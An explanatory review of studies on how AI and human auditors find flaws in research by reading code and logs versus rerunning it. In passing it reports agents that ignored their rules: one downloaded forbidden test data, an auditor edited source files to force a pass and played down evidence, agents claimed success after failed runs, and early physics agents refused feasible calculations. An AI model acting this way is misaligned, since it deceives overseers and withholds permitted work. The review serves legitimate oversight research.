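In 2025, Luo and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from reading code and logs without running the code. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check research projects produced by two AI scientist systems for one kind of flaw at a time. For each kind, it checked 200 projects, half of them flawed. In one condition the model saw only the paper, and in the other it also saw the logs and code.

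| Flaw | Flawed projects caught, paper only | Flawed projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects accused, paper only | Sound projects accused, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misusing a measure of success | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting whichever run did best on the test data | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
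| All four | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the model was right 51.4% of the time, hardly better than chance. When it also had the code and the logs, which list the runs that the paper leaves out, it was right 74.0% of the time. Unlike the MechEvalAgent comparison, this one measured recall directly, and recall rose by 31 percentage points although nobody ran any code. For the last kind of flaw, false accusations didn't fall, so the whole gain came from catching more flawed projects.

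Too few of the projects had data leakage or misused measures, so Luo and colleagues planted these flaws by hand. To create a leak, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. This made the flaws easier to find by reading alone, because the evidence was in the files that the model read. The duplicate photographs in the moth study would have been much harder to find this way, because nothing in the code or logs refers to them.

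The model also looks more useful than it would if flaws were rare, because half of the projects were flawed. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 projects have data leakage or one of the other flaws. At the overall rates in the table, the model would catch 78 of them but also wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound projects. Its precision would be only about 22%. An auditor that can run a test on each suspicion could clear many of those 270 before a person has to look at them.

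### Complete records

Agents have become much better at reading records since then. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that records every step it takes, including its queries, results and code changes. Separate audit agents can search these records. Some are allowed to run new analyses, but the ones in the two experiments below could not rerun the research. They could use shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) only to search and read what was already there.

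In the first experiment, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report that DiscoveryAgent had written about classifying stars, and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They did this five times, with a different selection of claims each time. An auditor running GPT-5.6-Sol then had to identify the altered claims. It got an F1 score of 0.965 out of 1 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. The second score is lower than the 0.667 it would have got by flagging all 50 claims.

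The way a system organises its records also mattered. Queen and colleagues repeated the test with reports and records from two other AI research systems, and the auditors did worse. In one case, the reported share of stars with a certain kind of measurement had been changed from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors caught this, because the true figure was in a separate file that the summary pointed to. In another case, the report had lost a warning that the same data was used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was spread across several experiments.

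The test that produced the 0.965 score included only errors that reading can find, so the score doesn't show that running code is unnecessary. Queen and colleagues changed the report and left the record alone, so the correct number was always somewhere in the files. If the research system had made a mistake in the original calculation, the report and the record would have agreed on the wrong number. FabScore's results have a similar explanation, since most of the fabricated results it found contradicted files the authors had saved.

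The second experiment tested whether an audit agent helps people. Eight reviewers had an hour to find errors that Queen and colleagues had planted in a paper about predicting the effects of mutations in proteins. Four received the paper and the code. The other four also received the full record and an audit agent to search it. Reviewers with the agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors, compared with 0.25 for the others.

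This 14-fold difference compares 14 discoveries with one, so the ratio could easily have been 5 or 30. The reviewers with the agent also had records that the others lacked, which might have helped them even without the agent. Still, the difference is hard to dismiss as luck, and the unassisted reviewers' single discovery shows how little people find in an hour with unfamiliar code. Of the 33 problems that the assisted reviewers reported, 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 may include both false alarms and real flaws that nobody had planted.

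Audit agents also found an error that nobody had planted. In an earlier round of the protein project, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data it was supposed to predict, although its instructions forbade this. An audit agent traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened. Queen and colleagues then restored the project to its state before that round, blocked the source and reran the rest. The audit agent contributed mainly by connecting entries in a very long record, which is a reading task.

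The audit agents that could run new analyses worked on three case studies, and there was no read-only auditor for comparison. One agent's new analysis weakened a finding. DiscoveryAgent had identified a group of genes in immune cells that both respond to many other genes and influence many others, and reported that these genes were especially likely to be possible drug targets. But scientists have studied some genes far more than others, and a well-studied gene has had more chances to be identified as a possible drug target. When the auditor repeated the analysis and adjusted for this, only the link with small-molecule drugs remained. A read-only auditor might have raised the same objection, but probably could not have determined how much of the finding would remain.

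### Checklists against tests

Software engineering provides a more direct comparison between reading and running code. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of picking the best of 16 attempts to fix a bug. In the paper's own method, an agent reads the project and writes a checklist, and a model then scores each attempt against the checklist without running any code. In one rival method, an agent writes tests and runs them on each attempt. The comparison covers 500 bugs and two models that wrote fixes.

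Choosing fixes with the checklist gave a working one for 54.2% of the bugs with one model's attempts and 40.6% with the other's, at least 3.5 percentage points more than any other method. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of writing good tests. A test has to run without errors and distinguish good fixes from bad ones, and an agent can get either part wrong.

This comparison matters for research because studies rarely come with tests. An auditor has to write its own test to run anything beyond the study's code, as the losing agents did here. A poor test may be less informative than a careful reading.

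The official tests used to decide which fixes worked were sometimes wrong too. Raghavendra and colleagues examined cases in which a fix passed the official tests but scored badly on the checklist. In 54% of them, the low score reflected a substantial problem, such as a fix that hid a bug's symptom without removing its cause. In the other 46%, the checklist's criticisms had little value, for example because they required one particular solution when others would have worked.

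*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* applies the same approach to 7,291 attempted fixes from 15 AI systems. For the average bug, the checklist scores a working attempt above a failing one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half, while guessing would give 50%. A checklist costs about 25 cents per bug, and scoring an attempt costs about half a cent.

But 17.9% of the failing attempts scored at least as high as the average working one. A judge that relies on such scores would approve many broken programs. The judge could also be inconsistent. Four attempts to fix one bug made the same effective change and nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. A deterministic test would have given all four the same result.

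Reading the code and running it each caught mistakes that the other missed. One attempt was supposed to stop a database library from grouping results by their default sort order. It also removed grouping for sort orders the user had asked for, which the task required it to keep. The attempt passed the official tests because none of them covered that case, but it scored only 0.083 on the checklist, partly because one item did.

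By contrast, an attempted fix to Astropy, a library for astronomers, scored 0.943 out of 1 even though a badly indented line prevented the program from loading. The judge was shown the line but missed the error. A basic syntax checker would have found it without running the program, and trying to start the program would also have revealed it.

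## Which flaws come to light only when the code is run?

Two large audits seem to give opposite answers. Huang, whose agents audited the transistor paper, also had agents reproduce 111 published physics papers. They raised 88 concerns, 85 of them (96.6%) only after a calculation. FabScore, which audited AI-written papers, attributed only 21 of its 1,479 faults (1.4%) to a conflict with the results of a new run. The agents in the two audits had different material and instructions, so neither percentage is the share of flaws that a reader would miss.

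### Reproducing 111 physics papers

All 111 papers were published between 2010 and 2024 and used Quantum ESPRESSO, free software that calculates the properties of materials from the quantum mechanics of their electrons. Huang gave each paper to a fresh agent running Claude Opus 4.6, along with short guides to the software. The agent had roughly two to four hours to read the whole paper, summarize it, list the results to reproduce, run the calculations one after another, and record how its numbers compared with the published ones. The agents worked from the papers' text and figures, so they reimplemented the calculations rather than rerunning the authors' own files.

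The agents tried to reproduce 571 numerical results and came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of them. That rate may slightly overstate their ability, because each agent decided which results were feasible. Early agents often refused a calculation because they wrongly decided that the software couldn't do it. In a test on 15 papers, these refusals disappeared once Huang added two guides and a rule that agents must consult them before giving up.

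The instructions didn't call for criticism, but the agents raised at least one substantive concern about 47 of the 111 papers (42%). In a batch of 50 papers run with the final instructions, they did so for 60%. Huang sorted the 88 concerns by when they first appeared.

| When the concern appeared | Concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| While reading | 3 | The energy with which a gas molecule sticks to a nanotube was over a thousand times too large to be plausible |
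| After a failed calculation | 22 | A key property of gallium arsenide came out near zero with one standard set of input files and normal with another |
| After comparing a successful calculation with the paper | 49 | An energy splitting in tungsten disulphide was 429 units, against 571 in the paper |
| After a cross-check with a second calculation | 14 | Two separate calculations put the vibrations of an iron alloy at roughly half the published frequencies |

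One of the three concerns from reading came from a corrupted file. The other two were the implausible energy and a paper that left out the atomic coordinates needed to repeat its calculation. Huang therefore reports that reading alone revealed a flaw in 2 of 111 papers (1.8%). The conference abstract has different figures (97.7% and 0.9%) because Huang later noticed that one concern came from a session in which no calculation had run.

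Of the 88 concerns, Huang labelled 21 as errors in the paper and 20 as biases. Another 14 are cases where he considered the agent's result better than the published one, and the rest include missing corrections and limitations of the method. The gallium arsenide example is one of the weaker concerns. The agent confirmed the paper's main point, that simpler methods fail for this material, and its concern was that the more advanced method is very sensitive to the choice of input files.

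The tungsten disulphide example is much stronger. In *Spin-orbital effects in metal-dichalcogenide semiconducting monolayers*, Reyes-Retana and Cervantes-Sodi (2016) calculated how an electron's spin affects its energy in materials a single layer thick. In some of these materials, the highest energy level that electrons fill splits in two, depending on the spin. They reported a splitting of 571 millielectronvolts (meV) for tungsten disulphide, but the agent got 429 meV, 25% less.

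The agent's result for molybdenum disulphide, a closely related material, served as a control and was within 2% of the published one. A general mistake in the agent's setup would probably have affected both materials, so the discrepancy more likely came from something specific to tungsten. The agent attributed it to the pseudopotential, a file that stands in for an atom's nucleus and inner electrons so that the program calculates only the outer ones. The splitting measured in laboratories is 400 to 410 meV, much closer to the agent's value than to the published one.

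### Could a reader have found these flaws?

A reader could at least have suspected that the tungsten result was wrong, because the original paper included the measurements. Reyes-Retana and Cervantes-Sodi printed their 571 meV beside measured values of 400 and 410 meV, and described this as good agreement. The same table gives 603 meV for tungsten diselenide, against a measured 450 meV. Both tungsten values are more than 30% too high, while the calculated values for the corresponding molybdenum compounds, 151 and 188 meV, are close to the measured ones.

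The methods section contains a hint of the cause. The researchers downloaded the molybdenum pseudopotentials from a public library but had to make the tungsten ones themselves. They checked the tungsten file against another standard set before building the version that includes the effect of spin, so the check they describe could not have revealed a problem with the splitting.

The agent had loaded this whole paper before it calculated anything, but it raised the concern only when its own number differed from the paper's. Huang added the comparison with experiment afterwards. The run was still useful because it showed that the same theory gives a realistic splitting with a different pseudopotential. From the table alone, a reader couldn't have ruled out that the theory itself fails for tungsten.

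The order in which an agent writes things down is weak evidence about what it needed to know. These agents had been told to reproduce results, and the summary they wrote before calculating was a plan for doing that. An agent that noticed a questionable assumption had little reason to mention it there. When Huang asked for criticism in the transistor audit, the agent listed 14 concerns before using any tool.

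Huang's coding rule also favoured running the code, because a concern that an agent suspected while reading and then confirmed with a calculation counted as found after a run. A keyword program did most of the sorting, and Huang, the paper's only author, checked part of it by hand. He then had a language model sort all 88 concerns again without seeing his answers. The model attributed 25 to reading, compared with Huang's 3, which lowers the share found after a run from 96.6% to 71.6%. In the 22 cases where they disagreed, the model judged that the agent's summary had already stated the substance of the concern and the run had only quantified it.

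The two codings agree on 66 of the 88 concerns, or 75%, but this is barely better than chance. Since both put most concerns in the same category, they would agree on about 70% even if they assigned them at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for this, is

κ = (0.750 − 0.701) / (1 − 0.701) ≈ 0.16,

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The boundary between reading and running is therefore too vague for either percentage to mean much.

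Every paper in the study had also already been through peer review. Reviewers mostly read, so they had presumably removed many of the errors that reading can find. The remaining flaws would tend to be ones that need a calculation to find, even if most flaws in first drafts don't.

Huang acknowledges nearly all of this. He writes that the result is "in part a selection effect" and predicts that reading would find a larger share of the flaws in papers that nobody has reviewed. He adds that the 96.6% describes when a concern surfaced, not what caused it, and that he isn't claiming that readers, human or AI, could not have found these problems. But in his introduction he writes that 96.6% of the concerns require execution and that only 1.8% are catchable by reading, which is hard to reconcile with these limits. The study can't support either statement because it didn't include an agent that was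 told to criticise the same papers without running anything.

There is some direct evidence that reading finds errors that reviewers missed. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the best model in a 2025 test found 21.1% of a set of serious known errors from the manuscripts alone. No model's precision was above 6.1%, and a reader with that precision would raise about 15 false alarms for each real error. Those models are now old, but even they found far more errors than the 1.8% figure would suggest.

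### Why FabScore's figures are so different

The AI-written papers that FabScore's agents checked came with code, and often with logs and result files, so an agent could find a wrong number by reading the files, without running anything. The physics agents had only the paper, so if a published number looked plausible and didn't contradict the rest of the text, they could challenge it only by recalculating it.

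The order of work widened the gap. The agent built by Chen and colleagues reads first, so any fault that both reading and running could expose counts in FabScore as found by reading. Huang's rule instead credited the run for suspicions that began with reading. The two studies could easily have put the same flaw in opposite categories.

FabScore also looks for mismatches between a paper and its workspace, most of which an auditor can find by comparing the two, while the physics agents raised broader scientific concerns, such as an unsuitable approximation or a missing correction. The tungsten paper would probably have passed a FabScore audit, because its log would have recorded the same 571 meV that the paper reports, and the methods section openly describes the home-made pseudopotential.

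Finally, most of FabScore's papers had never passed peer review, while all of Huang's had. FabScore's low figure fits Huang's prediction that reading finds more flaws in unreviewed work, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that this is only weak evidence for it.

*scicode-lint* (2026) gives a better indication of what peer review removes. It describes a tool that looks for mistakes in scientific code without running it. The tool examined code from published papers that apply AI to fields such as chemistry, biology and economics. In a sample that its developers had not used to refine it, 12 of 17 papers had at least one verified bug. The tool also raised many false alarms, and only 11% of its warnings about AI training were correct. Still, these papers were published with bugs that a reader of the code could have found. Peer review seems much better at removing errors from the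 text than from the code, which reviewers rarely open.

The physics study therefore shows which flaws remain to be found when an auditor has a reviewed paper but no code. FabScore's figures are probably a better guide for AI-written research that comes with its workspace, where much of the auditor's work is reading.

### What each kind of access reveals

In principle, very few flaws can be found only by running the code. A program's code, data and random seed largely determine its output, so a reader with unlimited patience could work out the output by hand. A flaw visible "only in a rerun" is therefore one that no reader would realistically find any other way.

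When a paper contradicts itself, an auditor can find the flaw by reading the text alone. Yue and colleagues describe a system that generates three-dimensional city scenes from written instructions. Its developers credited most of the improvement in image quality to a language model specialised in urban scenes. But their own ablation table showed that removing this model worsened the error score by 4.49 points, while removing a texture-enhancing component worsened it by 15.38.

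Auditors need the code when a paper is consistent but describes something its authors didn't do. In the audit of 75 AI-written papers by Meng and colleagues, one paper described a method for scheduling database operations with several special features, including a fast approximation that replaced most runs of a slow simulator. The submitted code had none of these features and called the full simulator every time. A rerun wouldn't have exposed this, because the program worked. *SciCoQA* (2026), a dataset of mismatches between papers and code, was created partly because code can run perfectly and score well while implementing a different method. Reading the code can also fail to expose the problem. The best models find only 46.7% of the real mismatches in such data, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*.

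Comparing a paper with the code's logs reveals numbers that changed between the run and the paper. In one experiment, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* started with 74 correct scientific programs, each with a log, a results file and a short report, and planted one fault in a copy of each. In 49 of the copies, the report, results file and log no longer agreed. A simple program caught all 49 by tracing every reported number back to its source, without a language model or a new run.

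Auditors need to rerun the code when the records match the paper but the code doesn't produce the recorded results, or when there are no records. The paper on the city-scene system gave an error score of 368.72 (lower is better), but two new runs gave 392.46 and 390.18. The runs differed by about 2 points from each other and by more than 20 from the paper. Yue and colleagues checked the reference images and the evaluation settings but couldn't explain the gap. The score compares statistics of many generated images with those of real ones, so nobody could have predicted the score by reading the code.

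**A probe** is needed when rerunning the original files would give the same wrong answer. The tungsten result seems to be such a flaw, because anyone who reran those files would have used the home-made pseudopotential and got 571 meV. The agent found the discrepancy because it used a different pseudopotential.

A later check in this order can miss flaws that an earlier one would catch. Meng and colleagues found a program that scored 0.697 by exploiting a gap in the evaluation, and a rerun reproduced the score. The program rearranged a table's columns differently in each block of rows, then restored the original column names so that the blocks fitted together again. This was visible in the code, but an auditor that only reran the program and compared scores would have missed it.

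### Hard cases

A careful reader can spot some data leaks from the paper alone, although only a run can show how much they matter. Suppose a paper reports that a hospital team had 4,000 scans from 800 patients, five from each, and tested its program on a random 20% of the scans. For any scan in the test set, the chance that the patient's other four scans are all in the test set too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. So for nearly every test scan, the program has trained on another scan of the same patient.

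But an auditor that only reads the code can't tell whether the program took advantage of the leak, because the program may have learned to recognise either individual patients or the disease. An auditor that runs the code can put all of each patient's scans in either the training set or the test set, then retrain the program. If accuracy falls from 94% to 78%, the published result substantially overstated how well the program works on new patients. If it falls to 93%, the mistake hardly affected the conclusion.

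Other leaks can't be inferred from the paper but are plain in the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists credited AI reviewers with 28 useful points that came from opening the submitted source code. One was a data leak that the manuscript gave no sign of but that could be found without running the code. The usual contrast between reading a paper and running its code therefore overlooks the many flaws that can be found by reading the code.

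Running code can also raise a suspicion that only reading the code can resolve. Luo and colleagues tested for leaks by secretly giving 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. With 30% of the labels wrong, a program that has perfectly learned the true rule should score about 70%, because its correct answers on the mislabelled examples are marked wrong. A score well above that suggests that the program has seen the test labels. In one of 20 runs, the AI scientist system Agent Laboratory reported 71%. When Luo and colleagues read the code, they found that the system had tested its program on only part of the data. With 500 examples, for instance, a score of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, so the extra point could easily be due to chance. The actual flaw was that the system's paper didn't mention the smaller test.

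An AI auditor can sometimes find flaws by reading the code that would seem to require a rerun. In the 25 remaining faulty copies in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the wrong number was the same in the log, the results file and the report, so the program that traced numbers to their sources caught none of them. An AI auditor that only read the files flagged 23 of the 25, and its reasoning was sound for 21. In one case, it worked out from the code that the answer should be 1, where the report gave 1,000. Rerunning the programs missed four of all 74 faulty copies, because the correct outputs were so close to zero that the wrong ones fell within the allowed tolerance.

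These programs were short enough to calculate by hand. The same kind of auditor did badly when it had to compare many entries, even though it had all the data it needed. Given tables of 120 rows, it missed the fault in all 20 that contained duplicated rows. Checking such a table for duplicates means comparing 7,140 pairs of rows, which is unreliable by reading but instant with a short script. The auditor was good, however, at noticing values that made no physical sense. In a table about superconductors, it pointed out that three atoms whose radii spanned a range of 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. Someone had converted that one value to a different unit.

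The auditing agent found a flaw in the city-scene system by reading its code and then running it. The developers had presented the system as controlled by the user's written instructions. In the code, however, the program received the instruction and then picked a description from a fixed list to guide the drawing of surfaces. This suggested that the instruction had no effect at that stage, but another file in the large project might still have passed it on. The agent therefore planned a test of the text control, which needed two rounds of repairs to the software's dependencies and launch settings before it worked. In the two runs, the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the surfaces, which the developers would find harder to dispute than a suspicion based on reading the code alone.

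## Why can an audit that ran everything still be wrong?

An auditor can run every script in a workspace and still clear a flawed study or find fault with a sound one. The experiment may not test the paper's claim, the auditor may fail to get good code working, its machine may behave differently from the one used in the study, or it may alter the code it was supposed to check.

### The code runs but doesn't test the claim

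Code can run without errors and still fail to reproduce an experiment correctly. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Execution*, for agents working with limited time and hardware. Their system, ABE-Ralph, had an agent reproduce 30 machine learning experiments, most of them well known, and then checked the agent's work. The code ran reliably in 93% of cases, but only 13 of the 30 runs passed every check. The other 17 had a total of 33 faults, of five kinds.

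| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | For DDIM, an image generator, the agent tested one of three required settings and skipped the comparison with the older method |
| Silent protocol degradation | 6 | For PEGASUS, which summarises text, the agent couldn't download the pretrained model, so it trained a new one on 50,000 examples |
| Method integrity collapse | 5 | For RAG, which finds relevant documents and then writes an answer, the agent replaced the part that writes with a simple text lookup |
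| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | 4 | The Vision Transformer, trained on a small dataset, lost to the older image classifiers it is supposed to beat |
| Quantitative key mismatch | 2 | For GraphSAGE, which learns from networks, the results file said "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |

The mislabelled results are only a nuisance. Incomplete runs would do little harm if the agent always reported that it had stopped early, but it didn't. In a test of PPO, a way of training programs by trial and error, all nine runs on continuous control tasks crashed. The agent still reported success on such tasks, based on a much simpler balancing game. Twelve of the 30 runs had at least one of the three remaining faults, which can produce a wrong answer that looks valid.

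The RAG example is less certain than it appears in the table, because an appendix describes it differently. In the appendix, the program answered from memory whenever it failed to find a document. It got 1.8% of those answers right, compared with 42.1% when the search worked. In both versions, the overall score is a poor measure of how well RAG itself works.

An auditor that shrinks an experiment to save time could easily mistake a reversed result for a refutation. Suppose method A's error rate after training on n examples is 5 + 3,000/n percent, and method B's is 10 + 1,000/n percent. With 10,000 examples, A gets 5.3% wrong and B gets 10.1% wrong. With 200 examples, A gets 20% wrong and B gets 15% wrong. A paper that recommends A for large datasets is correct, but an auditor that cut the data to 200 examples would find B better no matter how many times it repeated the test. The auditor should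 call such a reversal inconclusive unless the paper claims that A is also better at the smaller size.

To prevent such substitutions, ABE-Ralph sets the rules before the agent writes any code. A file lists the components the program must contain, the data to use, the methods to compare and the measure of success. If the graphics processor runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64.

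ABE-Ralph then makes three checks. The first concerns the numbers. If m and b are the scores of the new method and an older one in the rerun, and m₀ and b₀ are the scores in the paper, the rerun passes when

sign(m − b) = sign(m₀ − b₀) and |m − m₀| / |m₀| ≤ ε.

In the first check, the method that scored best in the paper has to score best again, and its score has to be within a tolerance ε of the published one. A program that looks up the answers could pass this check, so there are two more. In the second, a language model judges whether the experiment supports the paper's claims. In the third, a program searches the code for the required components.

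When Yu and colleagues removed one check at a time, the system's average score of 44.2 fell by 0.7 points without the number check, 1.6 without the code check and 5.5 without the language model's check. This fits the idea that a matching number is weak evidence. But the score rates the whole project, including its completeness, and doesn't count the faults each check caught. Also, in the published pseudocode, the number check only confirms that the results file has an entry for each dataset and method. If the real program doesn't compare the values either, removing the check would change little.

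The agent had written rules to follow, but 17 of the 30 runs still had faults. Anthropic's Claude Code received the same rules in its instructions and still often skipped parts of a network or reduced the image resolution so that the program would finish. The true number of faulty runs could be higher than 17, because a run counted as clean if it passed ABE-Ralph's own checks. The code check, for instance, searches for components by name, so it can pass a program in which a component has no effect on the output.

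### The auditor can't get good code to work

When a rerun fails, the fault may be the auditor's. The best way to measure this is to give agents results that are known to reproduce. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested agents this way in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, using 221 tasks from 54 papers. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. For the rest, the researchers had run the code by hand three times and got identical results.

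Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% and 35.8%. Part of the gap came from ordinary setup problems, such as missing packages and file paths that existed only on the authors' computers. Claude Code solved all of these, while Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of the tasks.

Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks, so all their errors were on results that do reproduce. Claude Code got about 7% of these reproducible results wrong, and Codex about 40%. Even 7% is high for an auditor. Suppose an auditor with that error rate checks 1,000 published results, of which 50 are wrong. It would fail to reproduce about 66 of the 950 correct ones, so even if it caught all 50 errors, more than half of the results it flagged would be correct.

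In *PaperRepro*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had agents running GPT-4o, an older model from 2024, rate the reproducibility of 112 social science papers on a four-point scale. The agents rated 44.6% of the papers correctly, or 50.9% after the researchers fixed errors in the benchmark. The published percentages imply that, on the original benchmark, the agents called 49 papers irreproducible and were wrong about 32 of them.

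In 14 of the 32 cases, the agents failed to set up the software. In seven, they chose the wrong script or ran the scripts in the wrong order, and in six, the code ran but they couldn't match its output to the paper. Two of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. These problems all arose before anyone could judge whether the papers' results were right.

PaperRepro reduces these failures by having one agent run the code and another give the rating, so that the second doesn't have to work through pages of error messages. The first agent also edits copies of the scripts to save every result to a file, because some scripts only show a figure on the screen. On a sample of 30 papers, the system rated 13 correctly with separate agents and 9 when a single agent did both jobs. The difference is only four papers, but separating the jobs adds little overhead.

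Machine learning papers are harder to reproduce, partly because many of them require training a model. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, giving each agent one attempt to reproduce each paper's central result. For papers released with code, data and trained models, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it also had to write the code.

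These rates probably understate what the strongest agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. Giving the tested agents a larger computing budget might not have helped much, since the average failed attempt used only 29% of its budget.

Salunkhe and colleagues identified a main cause for about 300 failures. In 63, the agent wrote its own implementation of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46, it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it tested the wrong one of the paper's released files. In another 76, it ran the right experiment, but its result differed from the published number by more than the tolerance. Nobody knows why those 76 results differed, because no person repeated the experiments on the same computers. The cause could be the agent, the hardware, a different random seed or an error in the paper.

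An auditor should be slow to draw conclusions from a crash. Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, cite earlier research in which about 74% of shared scripts in R, a language for statistics, failed to run on a clean machine. They made 130 broken versions of five fully reproducible studies by adding wrong file paths, removing packages or deleting parts of the analysis. All 130 crashed or gave wrong output at first, even though the published results were correct. Coding agents recovered the original results in 69% to 96% of cases, depending on the type of damage and the agent.

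Agents can also give up before they try. Huang's early physics agents did this until he added two short text guides and a rule to consult them before refusing. One guide covered the software's commands, and the other covered how to choose the files that describe each atom. In the 15-paper test, agents then attempted to calculate the vibrations of atoms for five papers, up from three. Huang added the guides and the rule together, so it isn't clear which helped more. The model hadn't changed, so the agents had been refusing work they were able to do.

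### Two machines, two verdicts

Sometimes the auditor does everything right but gets a different answer because of its computer. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured this with software tests, which are simpler than research code. They reran the tests six times for each of 1,929 recorded verdicts on whether a coding agent had solved a programming task. In 23 cases, all six runs contradicted the recorded verdict.

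Nine of the 23 involved tests that had to fetch a web page, and the new runs had no internet access. Seven followed a change to the list of tests that a solution had to pass. The last seven came from one task involving Django, a toolkit for building websites, and had no obvious cause. Then a member of the team repeated everything on a second machine. The seven solutions, which had passed all 42 runs on the first machine, failed all 42 on the second, with errors that matched the original record.

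An auditor with only the first machine would have seen six passes out of six for each solution and probably concluded that the record was wrong. More runs on that machine would only have made the auditor more confident. Ding and colleagues confirmed that the code and proposed solutions were the same on both machines, but they couldn't find out why the verdicts differed or say which was correct.

Cases like this were rare. Individual runs on the two machines agreed 99.5% of the time. The team also repeated the tests with newer versions of the software environments, which changed 16 of the 1,929 verdicts (0.8%). In eight of these, the tool that runs the tests was also a different version. None of the changes affected which coding agent ranked first. Research code may well vary more, since much of it trains models on graphics processors, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

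Whether research code runs can depend on the machine. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, the agent MiniMax-M2.7 failed to install the software for eight papers whose authors had released everything. Five of these failures occurred because a package had no ready-made version for the cluster's type of processor. A stronger agent met the same kind of problem and, for one paper, built the missing package from its source code.

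Before reporting a mismatch, an auditor can run a control, such as another result from the same workspace that nobody disputes. If the control fails too, the machine or the setup is probably the cause. But a control can pass even when other sound code fails. In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues tested solutions to 11 programming tasks offline, providing only the packages that the official solution needed. The official solutions passed every time, but six of 15 other accepted solutions failed, and all six passed once they had the packages they needed. The researchers had picked tasks where such failures were likely, so the 40% failure rate isn't typical. A rerun on a second machine is a stronger check than a control, though it takes more resources.

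### The auditor changes what it is checking

Auditors sometimes break their instructions to reach a verdict. In early runs, Bai and colleagues found that MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a study's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. When told to copy the code and run it exactly, it occasionally ran only some of the functions or altered the copy without saying so. It also played down bad evidence when it had no instructions for handling a failure.

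These habits are harmful because they are so similar to legitimate repairs. If an auditor is checking whether the authors' code runs, but rewrites a broken function before testing it, the study passes that check because of the auditor's code.

Besides restricting file access and tracking changes with version control, Bai and colleagues tightened the instructions, which nearly eliminated the edits and the playing down of evidence. But protecting the original files doesn't stop an agent from running an altered copy. A simple program could compare the copy with the original before each run and list every difference for a person or another agent to decide whether it matters.

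MechEvalAgent also uses a separate agent to check the results of each replication. RECLAIM provides good evidence for this separation. Its agents claimed success in 128 of 400 runs, but a separate grader, Claude Sonnet 5, found only 73 successes. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, and the grader found 10. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, claimed too few, reporting 19 when the grader found 27. The grader also made mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.82 for recognising successful reproductions when compared with human graders.

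A separate checker may share the first agent's weaknesses if both use the same model. The wording of the instructions can also influence either one. Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle changes in wording could push agents to search for an analysis that matched the published result.

MechEvalAgent requires an item to pass in all three audits, which makes it harder for one lenient run to clear a flawed study but also fails more sound ones. Suppose each run independently passes a sound study 90% of the time and a flawed one 30% of the time. The sound study then passes all three runs about 73% of the time (0.9³ = 0.729), and the flawed one about 3% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027).

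| Rule | Sound study passes | Flawed study passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 30% |
| At least two of three runs | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| All three runs | 72.9% | 2.7% |

The strict rule makes sense for a first screening, when someone will review every failure before acting on it, but it is a poor basis for rejecting a paper automatically.

A long checklist makes the problem worse. With 20 items and three runs, a study must pass 60 separate judgments to get a clean record. Even if a sound study has an independent 99% chance of passing each one, its chance of a clean record is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Bai and colleagues found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of the studies they audited. The rule may have produced some of those failures, although the human reviewers also found many in the same studies.

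Three runs of the same model aren't independent. If the model doesn't understand a statistical method, it will probably miss the same mistake every time, and the strict rule will catch fewer flawed studies than the table suggests.

Counting verdicts also ignores the reasons behind them. In the moth study, one run might compare the two folders and find 400 duplicate pictures, while two others pass the study without checking for duplicates. A majority vote would then pass it. It would be better to treat a single failing verdict as a reason to check the evidence. A reviewer could confirm the duplicates from the list in a minute, and could dismiss a complaint with no evidence just as quickly.

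### Studies that nobody can rerun

Some studies leave too little material for an auditor to repeat them. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public seeds, execution traces (records of what the system did) or both. Among the 19 systems that do AI and machine learning research, eight (42%) had at least one of the two.

The sample is small, and one person did most of the classification. A second person, who saw only the abstracts, agreed with the first about which materials were released for nine of ten systems. The researchers didn't test whether the public code runs, so an auditor could rerun at most 83% of the systems from public materials.

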